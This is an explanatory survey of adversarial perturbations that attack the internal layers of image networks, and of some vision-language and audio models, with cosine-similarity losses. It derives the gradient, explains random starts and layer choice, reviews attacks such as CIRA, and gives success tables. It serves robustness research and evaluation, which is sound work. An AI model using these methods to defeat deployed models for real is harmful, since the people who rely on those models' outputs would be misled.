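# Adversarial perturbations trained with cosine-similarity losses on a network's internal layers

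## Activations, adversarial perturbations and cosine similarity

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers, and each layer passes on an array of numbers called its activation. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to make the network fail. To design it, the attacker uses a loss, a number that an optimisation procedure lowers or, in many attacks, raises. Most attackers base the loss on the network's final answer. An attacker using a cosine loss instead picks one or more layers and compares each layer's activations for the original and changed inputs. The cosine of the angle between the two activations measures how closely their directions match, and the attacker adjusts the perturbation to make those directions as different as possible.

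### From the first layer to the class scores

Two designs of image network matter for almost everything that follows. The older one is the convolutional network. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described a family of them, including the 16-layer VGG-16, which is still a common test case. VGG-16 passes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels through 13 convolutional layers and then 3 fully connected ones. Each output number in a convolutional layer depends only on a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below. Two such layers in a row cover a 5 × 5 patch, and three cover 7 × 7. Five pooling steps, each of which halves the height and width of the array, enlarge the area covered further. An activation value in an early layer therefore reflects one small spot of the picture, while a value near the end reflects most of it.

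The arrays also shrink. The first layer of VGG-16 outputs about 3.2 million numbers, the last convolutional layer about 100,000, and the first two fully connected layers 4,096 each. The final linear layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. These 1,000 scores are the logits, which a fixed formula then turns into probabilities. The 4,096 numbers that enter the final linear layer are the last-layer feature, or penultimate activation. (The name is a little unfortunate, since the logits come after it.)

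The newer design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into squares and turns each square into a vector called a patch token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The tokens exchange information in every layer. The final class token, which is the network's last-layer feature, serves as a summary of the whole image and is the only token the classifier uses. The "Base" version has 12 layers and keeps 768 numbers per token throughout, so its activations don't shrink from layer to layer. An attacker chooses which layer to target and whether to disturb the class token, the patch tokens, or both.

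Whether a layer is "early", "middle" or "last" depends on the network's depth. The sixth layer is halfway through a 12-layer transformer but only about 5% of the way through a 121-layer network.

### The budget and projected gradient descent

The network receives x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the perturbation. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed in any input coordinate, which for an image means each colour value of each pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 10/255 lets each value move by at most 10 levels, about 4% of the range. Budgets vary widely between papers. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 1/255, while some other experiments use 16/255 or more, so a success rate means little without the budget.

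The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats three steps:

1. Take the gradient. With the network's weights fixed, compute how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each input value.
2. Step by its sign. Move every input value by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and ignore the gradient's size.
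3. Clip to the budget. Wherever the total change has passed ε, set it back to ε. For images, also keep every colour value between 0 and 255.

In symbols, for a loss L that the attacker wants to raise:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

If the attacker wants to lower the loss, the plus becomes a minus. With α = 2/255 and ε = 10/255, a colour value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after five steps and stays there. Using only the gradient's sign suits this kind of limit because the limit applies to each value separately. If the loss were linear, the best perturbation would change every value by the full ε, however little each one contributes.

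Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from small images and a loss on class labels, so it may not apply to a loss on a hidden layer.

### Label losses and activation losses

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient. The classic choice is a label loss, which measures how badly the network's class scores fit the correct class y. PGD then perturbs the input to increase this loss. This requires a label and a classifier that outputs class scores.

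An activation loss uses the network's own response to the clean input x as its reference, so it needs no labels. The attacker runs x through the network as far as the target layer, stores the activation, and then changes the input so that the activation at that layer moves away from the stored one. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) trains perturbations this way on the last-layer features of ordinary classifiers, using unlabelled images.

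Not needing a classifier is a bigger advantage than not needing labels. An attacker who has a classifier but no labels can use the classifier's prediction on the clean image in place of y, but many widely used image models come without a classifier. DINOv2, for instance, is an encoder that turns an image into vectors, and users build their own systems on top of it. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) points out that an attack designed for a classifier's output layer can't be used on such a model. The paper's "Away From Start" attack minimises the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for x + δ and for x, and it doesn't require knowing which classes the eventual system will distinguish.

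*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the same contrast by describing the whole system as an encoder f followed by a task head g. A label loss depends on both f and g, so the perturbation is made for one task and may be harmless for another. An activation loss depends only on f, so one changed image can damage classification, segmentation and any other task that uses the same vectors. In the paper's experiments, however, the attack made for a given task is still the strongest on that task. This is to be expected, because an activation loss contains no information about which directions affect the head's output, and a last-layer feature can move a long way without changing which class scores highest.

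### Cosine similarity

To say that an activation has "moved away" the attacker needs a measure. Cosine similarity treats each activation as an arrow and looks only at the angle between the two arrows. For activations a and b (flattened into lists of n numbers if they are arrays):

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products; ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 when they are opposite. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine 1 although the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them is 5. The cosine loss is this number computed on clean and perturbed activations at the target layer, and the attacker minimises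 it.

VGG-16 sets negative numbers to zero in all its hidden layers, so the cosine between two of its last-layer features can't fall below 0, and a cosine of 0 means the two features have no active entries in common. Pulfer and colleagues noticed that in some encoders the vectors for different images sit off to one side of the origin, which distorts the angles. They therefore subtract the average vector before taking the cosine.

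Some models make their predictions using cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of the vectors being compared. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, classifies an image by converting it and a set of candidate descriptions into vectors, then choosing the description whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

### White-box tests, transfer and universal perturbations

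The easiest test of a perturbation is a white-box attack, in which the attacker applies it to the same model whose gradients produced it. Often the attacker can't access the target model's weights, so they make the perturbation on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on another model or task.

An attack can succeed far more often on its surrogate than on other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with a budget of 16/255. The plain iterated sign step on a label loss fooled its surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. The strongest of the methods that vary the input during the attack reached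 90.6% on that transformer, so beating plain PGD at transfer is a low bar. Wang and colleagues list losses on internal features as a separate family of remedies.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every input, instead of making a new one for each. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that these exist for standard classifiers. It measured them by the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added. This measure doesn't require correct labels either. A perturbation made from 10,000 images with a budget of 10 colour levels had a fooling rate of 78.3% on VGG-16, measured on images not used to make it. One made on the similar VGG-19 also changed 53.6% of the predictions of GoogLeNet, which has a quite different architecture.

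### The Activation Attack of 2019

Researchers attacked internal activations before they used cosine similarity to compare them. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) changed a source image, by at most 10 levels per colour value, until its activation at a chosen layer was close in Euclidean distance to that of an unrelated "guide" image. When they attacked a late layer on 100 random pairs, the network never gave the changed image the source's class, and it gave the guide's class in 95% of cases. Across several networks, an average of 54% of the changed images also fooled a network other than the one they were made on, though usually not into predicting the guide's class.

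In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues turned this into an attack designed for transfer in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that networks trained on similar data learn similar intermediate features, so a perturbation that disturbs those features in the surrogate should also disturb them in the victim. Their Activation Attack picks a target class at random and, from a small library of images of that class, selects the one whose activation at layer L is furthest from the source image's. It then takes ten signed-gradient steps to reduce the Euclidean distance between the two activations. The gradient starts at layer L and doesn't pass through the later layers or the classifier, so the attack changes the predicted class only indirectly.

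Perturbations from three surrogates were tested on a separate ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.07 (about 18/255). CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes. Each pair of figures lists the Activation Attack first and the best attack on a label loss second.

| Surrogate | Best layer L | Victim gives a wrong class | Victim gives the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 21 | 91.5% / 84.1% | 75.1% / 42.5% |
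| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 80.8% / 76.2% | 55.6% / 37.7% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 7 | 80.6% / 47.8% | 2.6% / 2.3% |

The comparison somewhat favors the Activation Attack, because its results come from the best of many layers tried, while a label loss involves no choice of layer. But Inkawhich and colleagues also found that, for a given surrogate, the same layers worked well against every victim they tried. An attacker could therefore find a good layer by testing on a second model of their own before attacking the real victim.

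Some later attacks still pull an image's features towards those of a target image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) does this by raising the cosine similarity between the two images' features. Others use the cosine loss described above, which pushes the activation away from its clean value and needs no target image.

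In the 2019 results, the best layer varied with the network and dataset, as the second column of the table shows. It was deep in the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, in the middle of VGG19, and much earlier in the DenseNet trained on ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues noticed that good layers tended to separate the classes well, but they called none of their explanations conclusive. Ye and colleagues, who want universal perturbations, use the last-layer feature, where images of one class cluster together late in training (neural collapse). Someone attacking a shared encoder has no particular classifier in mind. These differences leave open which layer an attacker should use to compute the loss, and for what purpose.

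## The loss function and its gradient

Write h(x) for the activation that the target layer outputs on input x. The cosine loss for that layer is

L(δ) = cos( h(x), h(x + δ) )

and the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that makes L as small as possible. The clean activation h(x) stays fixed throughout, and only h(x + δ) changes with δ. To train the universal perturbation FG-UAP, Ye and colleagues average this loss over a batch of images.

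To attack m layers at once, the attacker adds up their cosines, with a weight for each layer:

L(δ) = w₁ · cos₁ + w₂ · cos₂ + … + wₘ · cosₘ

Setting all but one of the weights to zero gives the single-layer loss. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, weights layers by their estimated importance. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so a layer with values in the hundreds does not automatically outweigh one with values below 1, as it would in a sum of Euclidean distances.

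The same loss appears in the literature with different signs and scales. Ye and colleagues minimise the cosine. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (Kreyssig and Woodland, 2020) maximises ½ − ½cos, which runs from 0 for matching directions to 1 for opposite ones. Maximising 1 − cos or −cos is equivalent, because the gradients differ only by a constant factor. The direction of an attack depends on whether it minimises or maximises the loss. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) minimises 1 − cos to pull activations towards a reference instead of pushing them away from one.

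### One vector or many

The cosine formula takes two lists of numbers, but most layers' outputs have more structure than a single list. With the "Base" vision transformer, an attacker can either flatten all 197 tokens into one list of 151,296 numbers and compute a single cosine, or compute a cosine for each token and average the results.

The average of the per-token cosines can differ a lot from the cosine of the flattened activations. Suppose a layer has two tokens, whose activation vectors have lengths 10 and 1. If a perturbation turns the short vector by 90° and leaves the long one alone, the average drops from 1 to 0.5, but the flattened cosine drops only to 100/101, or about 0.99. If it turns the long vector instead, the average is again 0.5, but the flattened cosine is about 0.01. As long as the perturbation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, the flattened cosine is the average of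 the per-token cosines weighted by squared length.

Averaging is common in attacks on multimodal models. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks such models through their audio input, averages equally over all positions in the audio vector sequence. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) compares two token-by-token attacks on vision-language models. TokRA gives every token the same weight, while a version of *PA-Attack* (2026) gives more weight to tokens with longer vectors, which brings it closer to flattening.

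The same choice arises for convolutional layers, with positions in place of tokens. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 positions with 512 numbers at each. The choice doesn't arise for the last-layer feature of an ordinary classifier, because that feature is already a single vector.

### The gradient

Write h for the clean activation, h' for the perturbed one and θ for the angle between them. A hat marks a vector divided by its own length, so ĥ = h / ‖h‖. The loss is then

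L = (ĥ · h') / ‖h'‖

Both the top and the bottom depend on h'. The derivative of ĥ · h' is ĥ, and the derivative of 1/‖h'‖ is −h'/‖h'‖³. The product rule gives

∇L = ĥ / ‖h'‖ − (ĥ · h') h' / ‖h'‖³

and since ĥ · h' = ‖h'‖ cos θ, this simplifies to

∇L = (ĥ − cos θ · ĥ') / ‖h'‖

Kreyssig and Woodland derive the same expression, apart from a factor of −½ that comes from their convention. *Right Makes Might* (2026), which uses cosine similarity to train language models to reason, derives it by differentiating the step that divides a vector by its length.

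The bracketed term is the clean direction ĥ minus its component along h'. It is perpendicular to h' and points in the direction that would turn h' back towards h, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction.

The gradient is perpendicular to h', because the dot product of ĥ' with the bracket is cos θ − cos θ = 0. This is expected, since stretching h' doesn't change the angle. The squared length of the bracket is 1 − 2cos²θ + cos²θ = sin²θ, so the size of the gradient is sin θ / ‖h'‖.

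Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, study these two facts in networks trained to raise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of related inputs. They prove that a gradient step applied directly to a vector can never shorten it, because the step is perpendicular to the vector and the new vector is the hypotenuse of the right triangle they form. An attacker, however, can change h' only by changing the pixels. Backpropagation converts the gradient on h' into a gradient on the pixels, using how strongly each activation value responds to each input value. The resulting change to the pixels turns h' but may also lengthen or shorten it.

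Draganov and colleagues also show that long vectors slow training down, because the gradient is divided by ‖h'‖. This doesn't affect an attacker who uses signed steps and a single target vector, since the factor is the same for every pixel and the sign discards it. But when the loss is averaged over tokens, if two tokens have turned by the same angle and respond equally strongly to the pixels, the one with the shorter vector contributes more to the gradient.

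### A worked example

Take h = (3, 4) and h' = (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The unit vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and

∇L = ( (0.6, 0.8) − 0.96 · (0.8, 0.6) ) / 5 = (−0.0336, 0.0448)

The dot product of the gradient with (4, 3) is zero, as it should be. Its norm is (sin θ)/5 = 0.28/5 = 0.056. To lower the cosine, the attacker moves against the gradient, which raises the first entry of h' and lowers the second. A plain step of ten times the gradient takes h' to (4.336, 2.552). This lowers the cosine to 0.923 and increases the length slightly, to 5.03.

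Rescaling h' shows how this differs from Euclidean distance:

| h' | Cosine with (3, 4) | Size of the cosine gradient | Euclidean distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) | 0.96 | 0.112 | 2.69 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.056 | 1.41 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.028 | 5.39 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The first three rows have the same direction and so the same cosine, but their distances from h vary almost fourfold.

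An attack on Euclidean distance can therefore use much of its perturbation budget to lengthen the activation. At (8, 6), the direction that increases the distance fastest is (5, 2), which is about 15° from h' itself, so most of a step in that direction makes the activation longer. If the next layer is a linear classifier with no constant terms, lengthening its input multiplies all the logits by the same factor, and the predicted class stays the same. The cosine loss does not reward such a change, but it also does not measure any damage that a change in length could do, for instance to the network's confidence.

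Ye, Qin and colleagues found the cosine version of their attack far more effective than versions using Euclidean distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of difference between probability distributions). *VEAttack* (2025) uses cosine similarity on patch tokens rather than a Euclidean loss, which may concentrate the change in a few dimensions.

The two measures are closely related all the same. For unit vectors,

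‖ĥ − ĥ'‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

In the example, ĥ − ĥ' is (−0.2, 0.2), and its squared length is 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96. Minimising the cosine is therefore the same as maximising the Euclidean distance between the two activations after scaling each to length 1.

Pearson correlation, another close relative of cosine similarity, is the cosine of two vectors after subtracting from each the average of its own entries. It therefore stays the same when a constant is added to every entry of a vector or when the vector's length changes. Centring can greatly change the cosine. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the cosine goes from 0.96 to −1. This is an extreme case, because with only two entries the correlation is always 1 or −1, unless a vector's entries are equal. Pulfer and colleagues use a different kind of centring, which subtracts a separate amount from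 each entry.

### Starting from zero

At δ = 0 the two activations are identical, so θ = 0 and sin θ = 0. The cosine is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is exactly zero, which gives the attacker no direction in which to change δ. The gradient for a universal perturbation is also zero there, because it is an average of per-image gradients that are all zero. A loss on the correct label generally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

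The usual remedy is to start from a little random noise. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) perturbs images to train more robust classifiers, using a loss on the network's outputs that also has zero gradient at the clean input. It therefore adds Gaussian noise of scale 0.001 before the first step. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attack image encoders with a squared Euclidean distance, which also has zero gradient at the clean input, and use noise of scale 10⁻⁶ on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

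Such tiny noise can be enough because of how the loss behaves near its peak. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, and θ grows in proportion to δ, so doubling a small perturbation roughly quadruples its effect. Some directions of δ turn the activation much faster than others. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) showed, for a loss on output probabilities, that the most damaging small perturbation is the dominant eigenvector of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and that an attacker can find it approximately without computing the matrix:

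1. Pick a random direction and move a tiny distance along it.
2. Compute the gradient there, which is no longer zero.
3. Scale the gradient to unit length, use it as the new direction, and repeat if necessary.

Kreyssig and Woodland applied this to the cosine between speaker embeddings, vectors of 32 numbers that a network computes from about two seconds of speech. One round was enough, and further rounds hardly changed the direction. That single gradient increased the cosine distance by up to 10,000 times compared with the random noise they started from. The noise itself does almost no damage, but it moves the attack off the flat spot so that the gradient gives a useful direction.

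Some published algorithms add no noise. FG-UAP starts at δ = 0, where its true gradient is zero, yet it works, probably because of rounding error. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so two quantities that should cancel exactly often leave a tiny remainder, and the computed gradient is very small instead of zero. FG-UAP updates δ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step, this turns even a tiny gradient into a step of nearly the full learning rate, provided the gradient is well above the small constant (usually 10⁻⁸) that Adam adds to prevent division by zero. Ye and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.02 on convolutional networks, with a budget of 10/255, or about 0.039. A first step driven by rounding error could therefore use up about half the budget in an essentially arbitrary direction, and later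 steps would have a nonzero true gradient.

This is inferred from the published algorithm rather than measured, and the code may contain a random start that the pseudocode omits. PGD's signed step would magnify rounding error in the same way, since it moves a coordinate equally far whether the gradient there is 10⁻⁹ or 1. But if the cancellation were exact, δ would never move, so explicit noise is safer.

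### How low the cosine can go

A cosine can generally fall to −1, but it cannot fall below 0 when both activations are taken after a ReLU, as in VGG-16's hidden layers. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so neither activation has negative entries and their dot product is at least zero.

Often the attacker can't even reach a cosine of 0. In the worked example, lowering the cosine means raising the first entry of h' and lowering the second. Without a ReLU, h' could turn through (5, 0), where the cosine is 0.6, to (4, −3), where it is 0, and on to (−3, −4), where it is −1. With a ReLU, h' has to stop at (5, 0). The gradient there is (0, 0.16), so lowering the second entry would still reduce the loss, but the ReLU holds that entry at zero and passes no gradient back to the pixels. To reach a cosine of 0, the attacker has to set every entry that is active in the clean activation to zero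 and make at least one other entry positive. This requires the clean activation to contain at least one zero.

Cosine similarity ranges from 0 to 1 after a ReLU, but it can fall to −1 for logits and vision-transformer tokens, which can have negative entries. A final cosine of 0.1 is therefore close to the minimum after a ReLU, but only about halfway from 1 to −1 on a transformer's tokens. *Dominant Patterns* gives the range as 0 to 1, which is correct after a ReLU but not for the logits, where Ye, Qin and colleagues computed the loss when they compared similarity measures. *SoundBreak* describes its loss as pushing the audio vectors towards a right angle with their clean versions, but if the vectors can have negative entries, the loss keeps falling beyond 90°.

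### Pulling towards a reference

Pushing away from the clean activation doesn't specify where the perturbed activation should end up. An attacker can instead choose a reference vector r and maximise cos(r, h(x + δ)). The gradient with respect to h' is the same as before with r̂ in place of ĥ, but the attacker now ascends it. If r is fixed and not parallel to h(x), this gradient is nonzero at δ = 0.

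The reference can come from another image, which lets the attacker choose what the model should perceive. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* does this with vision-language models, matching the two images' tokens position by position. *PA-Attack* in its original form pulls the tokens towards a "prototype" chosen to be unlike the clean image, and gives more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention.

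Ye, Qin and colleagues take as their reference the activation that the network produces for the perturbation alone, with no image underneath, and maximise

cos( h(δ), h(x + δ) )

over many images x. If this reached 1 for every image, the direction of the activation would depend only on δ and the images would no longer matter. That is a natural aim for a universal perturbation. Here the reference moves as δ changes, so the gradient has two parts, one through each activation. Starting at δ = 0 causes no difficulty, because h(0) is the network's response to a blank input, which generally points in a different direction from its response to a photograph.

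A random vector can also serve as the reference. The researchers who tried this on segmentation models preferred it to the alternatives.

### The cosine internal representation attack

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. It typically consists of an encoder, called the backbone, and a head that produces the pixel labels. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) introduced the cosine internal representation attack (CIRA). CIRA draws a vector z with entries chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, then uses Adam to maximise the cosine between z and the backbone's output for the perturbed image, clipping the perturbation to the budget after each step. Each step takes less compute than a step on a label loss because CIRA never runs the head.

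Halmosi and Jelasity report that this form was the most effective in a preliminary study, but give no figures for the forms they rejected. They argue that it works because a random vector in high dimensions almost certainly has a very low cosine with any other vector, so moving towards z means moving far from the clean features. That would be true if z's entries were positive and negative equally often. With entries between 0 and 1, two independent random vectors have a cosine of about 0.75 (the average product of two entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3). Every such z also lies about 30° from the vector whose entries are all equal. Pulling the features towards z therefore largely evens them out, which would destroy the pattern the head relies on. The non-zero gradient at the start may also help.

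The experiments used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the segmentation network PSPNet, and a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area they cover together, then averages over classes. A perfect score is 100.

Some of the models had undergone adversarial training, in which perturbed images make up half or all of each training batch. Halmosi and Jelasity also tested CIRA+, which weights the cosine objective and an ordinary label loss equally. All the attacks below ran for 120 steps. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

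| Training of the model | No attack | Label loss, PGD | Label loss, Adam | CIRA | CIRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.6 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| DDC-AT, half perturbed | 71.7 | 14.28 | 12.96 | 10.89 | 0.53 |
| PGD, half perturbed | 69.0 | 14.66 | 14.83 | 14.38 | 0.72 |
| PGD, all perturbed | 42.5 | 11.32 | 11.19 | 35.09 | 13.79 |
| CIRA+, all perturbed | 54.9 | 11.04 | 10.02 | 25.66 | 12.27 |

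Every attack succeeds almost completely on the normal model, so that model is little help in comparing the attacks. On the two models trained on half-perturbed batches (DDC-AT is an earlier published defence), CIRA alone does slightly better than the label loss, and combining the two reduces the score to almost zero. The optimiser can't explain this, because Adam on the label loss alone leaves these models at about 13 to 15. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesise that training on half-perturbed batches hides the useful gradients of the label loss without making the model robust, and that a loss on the backbone's features gives the attack another source of useful gradients.

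The order reverses on the models trained entirely on perturbed images. CIRA alone leaves the PGD-trained model at 35.09, not far below its clean score of 42.5, while PGD on the label loss reduces it to 11.32. CIRA+ is also slightly weaker than the label loss there. Testing that model with CIRA alone would greatly overestimate its robustness.

A follow-up, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024), suggests that the internal layer wasn't essential to exposing the weak models. It replaced CIRA with ten attacks on the network's output. Using the most damaging attack for each image cut the mIoU of the DDC-AT version of PSPNet on Cityscapes to 0.01. One of the ten uses cosine similarity, but between the logits and the correct labels, so it needs labels. On another segmentation network with DDC-AT training, it reduced a per-image version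 of mIoU from 49.63 to 0.64. An ordinary label loss with the same optimiser reached 1.09, after 200 steps instead of the earlier paper's 120.

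## Theoretical arguments about which layer to attack

A classifier's final linear layer receives nothing but the last-layer feature. Any perturbation that changes the prediction must therefore change that feature, whereas later layers can cancel a change made to an earlier activation. This is the simplest argument for computing the cosine loss at the last layer. The form of the final layer supports it too. Class c gets the score

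s_c = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the last-layer feature, w_c is a vector of learned weights and b_c is a learned constant called the bias. If all the biases are zero, the top class depends only on the direction of h.

Turning the feature is necessary in that case, but it isn't sufficient to change the class. VGG-16's final layer converts 4,096 numbers into 1,000 scores, so at least 3,096 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on any score. A perturbation that moves the feature a long way in one of those directions lowers the cosine without changing the prediction, though the ReLU before the feature limits how far this can go. The argument still needs some link between directions and classes.

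### Neural collapse and the right angle

Neural collapse provides such a link. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Write μ_c for the mean last-layer feature of class c, μ_G for the mean over all classes, and m_c = μ_c − μ_G for the centred class mean. As training went on, four things happened:

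1. The features of each class gathered at their class mean μ_c.
2. The centred means m_c approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C−1) between any two of the C classes. This is as far apart as C equally spaced directions can be.
3. Each weight vector w_c lined up with its centred mean m_c.
4. Picking the highest score became equivalent to picking the nearest class mean.

Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the final layer is the best one for the given features. For a final layer fitted by squared error, the scores become

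s_c = α m_c · (h − μ_G) + 1/C

with α positive. The biases haven't vanished here. They move the origin to μ_G, so the class depends on the direction of the centred feature h − μ_G. The term 1/C is the same for every class and can be ignored.

If an image of class y has centred feature m_y, and a perturbation turns that feature until it is at a right angle to m_y, the score of class y becomes 0. The centred means sum to zero if the classes are of equal size, so the scores of all the classes also sum to zero. The other C−1 scores then sum to zero, so either at least one is positive and another class wins, or all are zero and every class ties.

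Three classes are enough to show how this works. Let the centred means be (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0), with α = 1, and start from an image of class 1:

| Perturbed centred feature | Cosine with class 1's mean | Scores of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.25, −0.25 | class 1 |
| (0.5, 0.87, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | tie of 1 and 2 |
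| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | class 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | tie of all three |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | tie of 2 and 3 |

Class y can't have the single highest score once the feature vector is at a right angle to the class's mean. A perturbation that turns the vector straight towards another class mean changes the prediction sooner, at the halfway point. With ten classes the means are 96.4° apart, so a turn of 48.2° is enough, which is a cosine of 0.67. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about 0.71. At a cosine of −1, all the wrong classes get the same score, so the minimum of the loss doesn't favour any particular wrong answer.

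The right-angle argument assumes only that the weights align with the centred means, that features gather at those means, and that the means sum to zero. It doesn't require the means to be at equal angles to one another. That would be impossible for 1,000 means in the class token of the "Base" vision transformer, because they would need 999 dimensions and the token has 768.

### Where real features depart from the ideal

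The usual cosine loss compares h with h' without centring the features. Suppose that μ_G in the three-class example is (0, 0, 3). Class 1's features are then at (1, 0, 3) and class 2's at (−0.5, 0.87, 3). The cosine between them is 0.85, so a perturbation that moved the feature all the way from one class to the other would barely change the loss. Moving the feature to (1, 0, 0) instead lowers the cosine to 0.32, but the scores stay at 1, −0.5 and −0.5 and the network still predicts class 1. An attacker using uncentred features may therefore use much of the perturbation budget to remove the component that all classes share. Subtracting the average vector first, as Pulfer and colleagues do for shared encoders, avoids this.

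Collapse also occurs on training images specifically. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that it fails on test images, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. Even on training images, full collapse requires training long after the network reaches zero error, although *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend appears earlier. An attacker usually perturbs images that the network has never trained on. The clean features of these images are scattered around the class mean, so a perturbed feature at a right angle to the clean feature isn't quite at a right angle to the mean.

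Su and colleagues provide evidence that a small change to the pixels can turn the feature that far, which does not follow from the geometry. They attacked collapsed VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 training images, using ten PGD steps on a label loss with a budget of 8/255. The perturbed features "leaped" to the neighbourhood of another class's mean. Their lengths varied, but their angles to that mean were small. Gaussian noise of about the same size hardly disturbed the clusters.

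The label loss in this experiment turned the features by about 96°, even though it contains no cosine. The geometry therefore gives the cosine loss no clear advantage over a label loss on a collapsed classifier with known weights, except that the cosine loss doesn't need labels.

### From one class to every image

Ye and colleagues instead use neural collapse to explain why universal perturbations exist and where to look for them. They reason that if the images of a class have nearly the same last-layer feature, a perturbation that fools a few of them should fool the rest. The logits collapse even more completely, but Ye and colleagues prefer the last-layer feature because its space is more expressive and gives the attacker more freedom to choose a direction.

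The first step of this reasoning has a gap. Collapse means that two clean images x₁ and x₂ have nearly equal features. A universal perturbation needs h(x₁ + δ) and h(x₂ + δ) to move in useful ways too, and two functions can agree at a point and have quite different slopes there. For small δ,

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + J(x) δ

where J(x), the Jacobian, is the table of how strongly each activation value responds to each pixel. Collapse constrains h(x) and leaves J(x) open.

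Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the input direction that changes a hidden layer's activations most, which is a generalised singular vector of the layer's Jacobian. Using 64 images, they built perturbations that fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images. This argument for attacking hidden layers requires images to share sensitive input directions, whatever their features are, and doesn't involve collapse.

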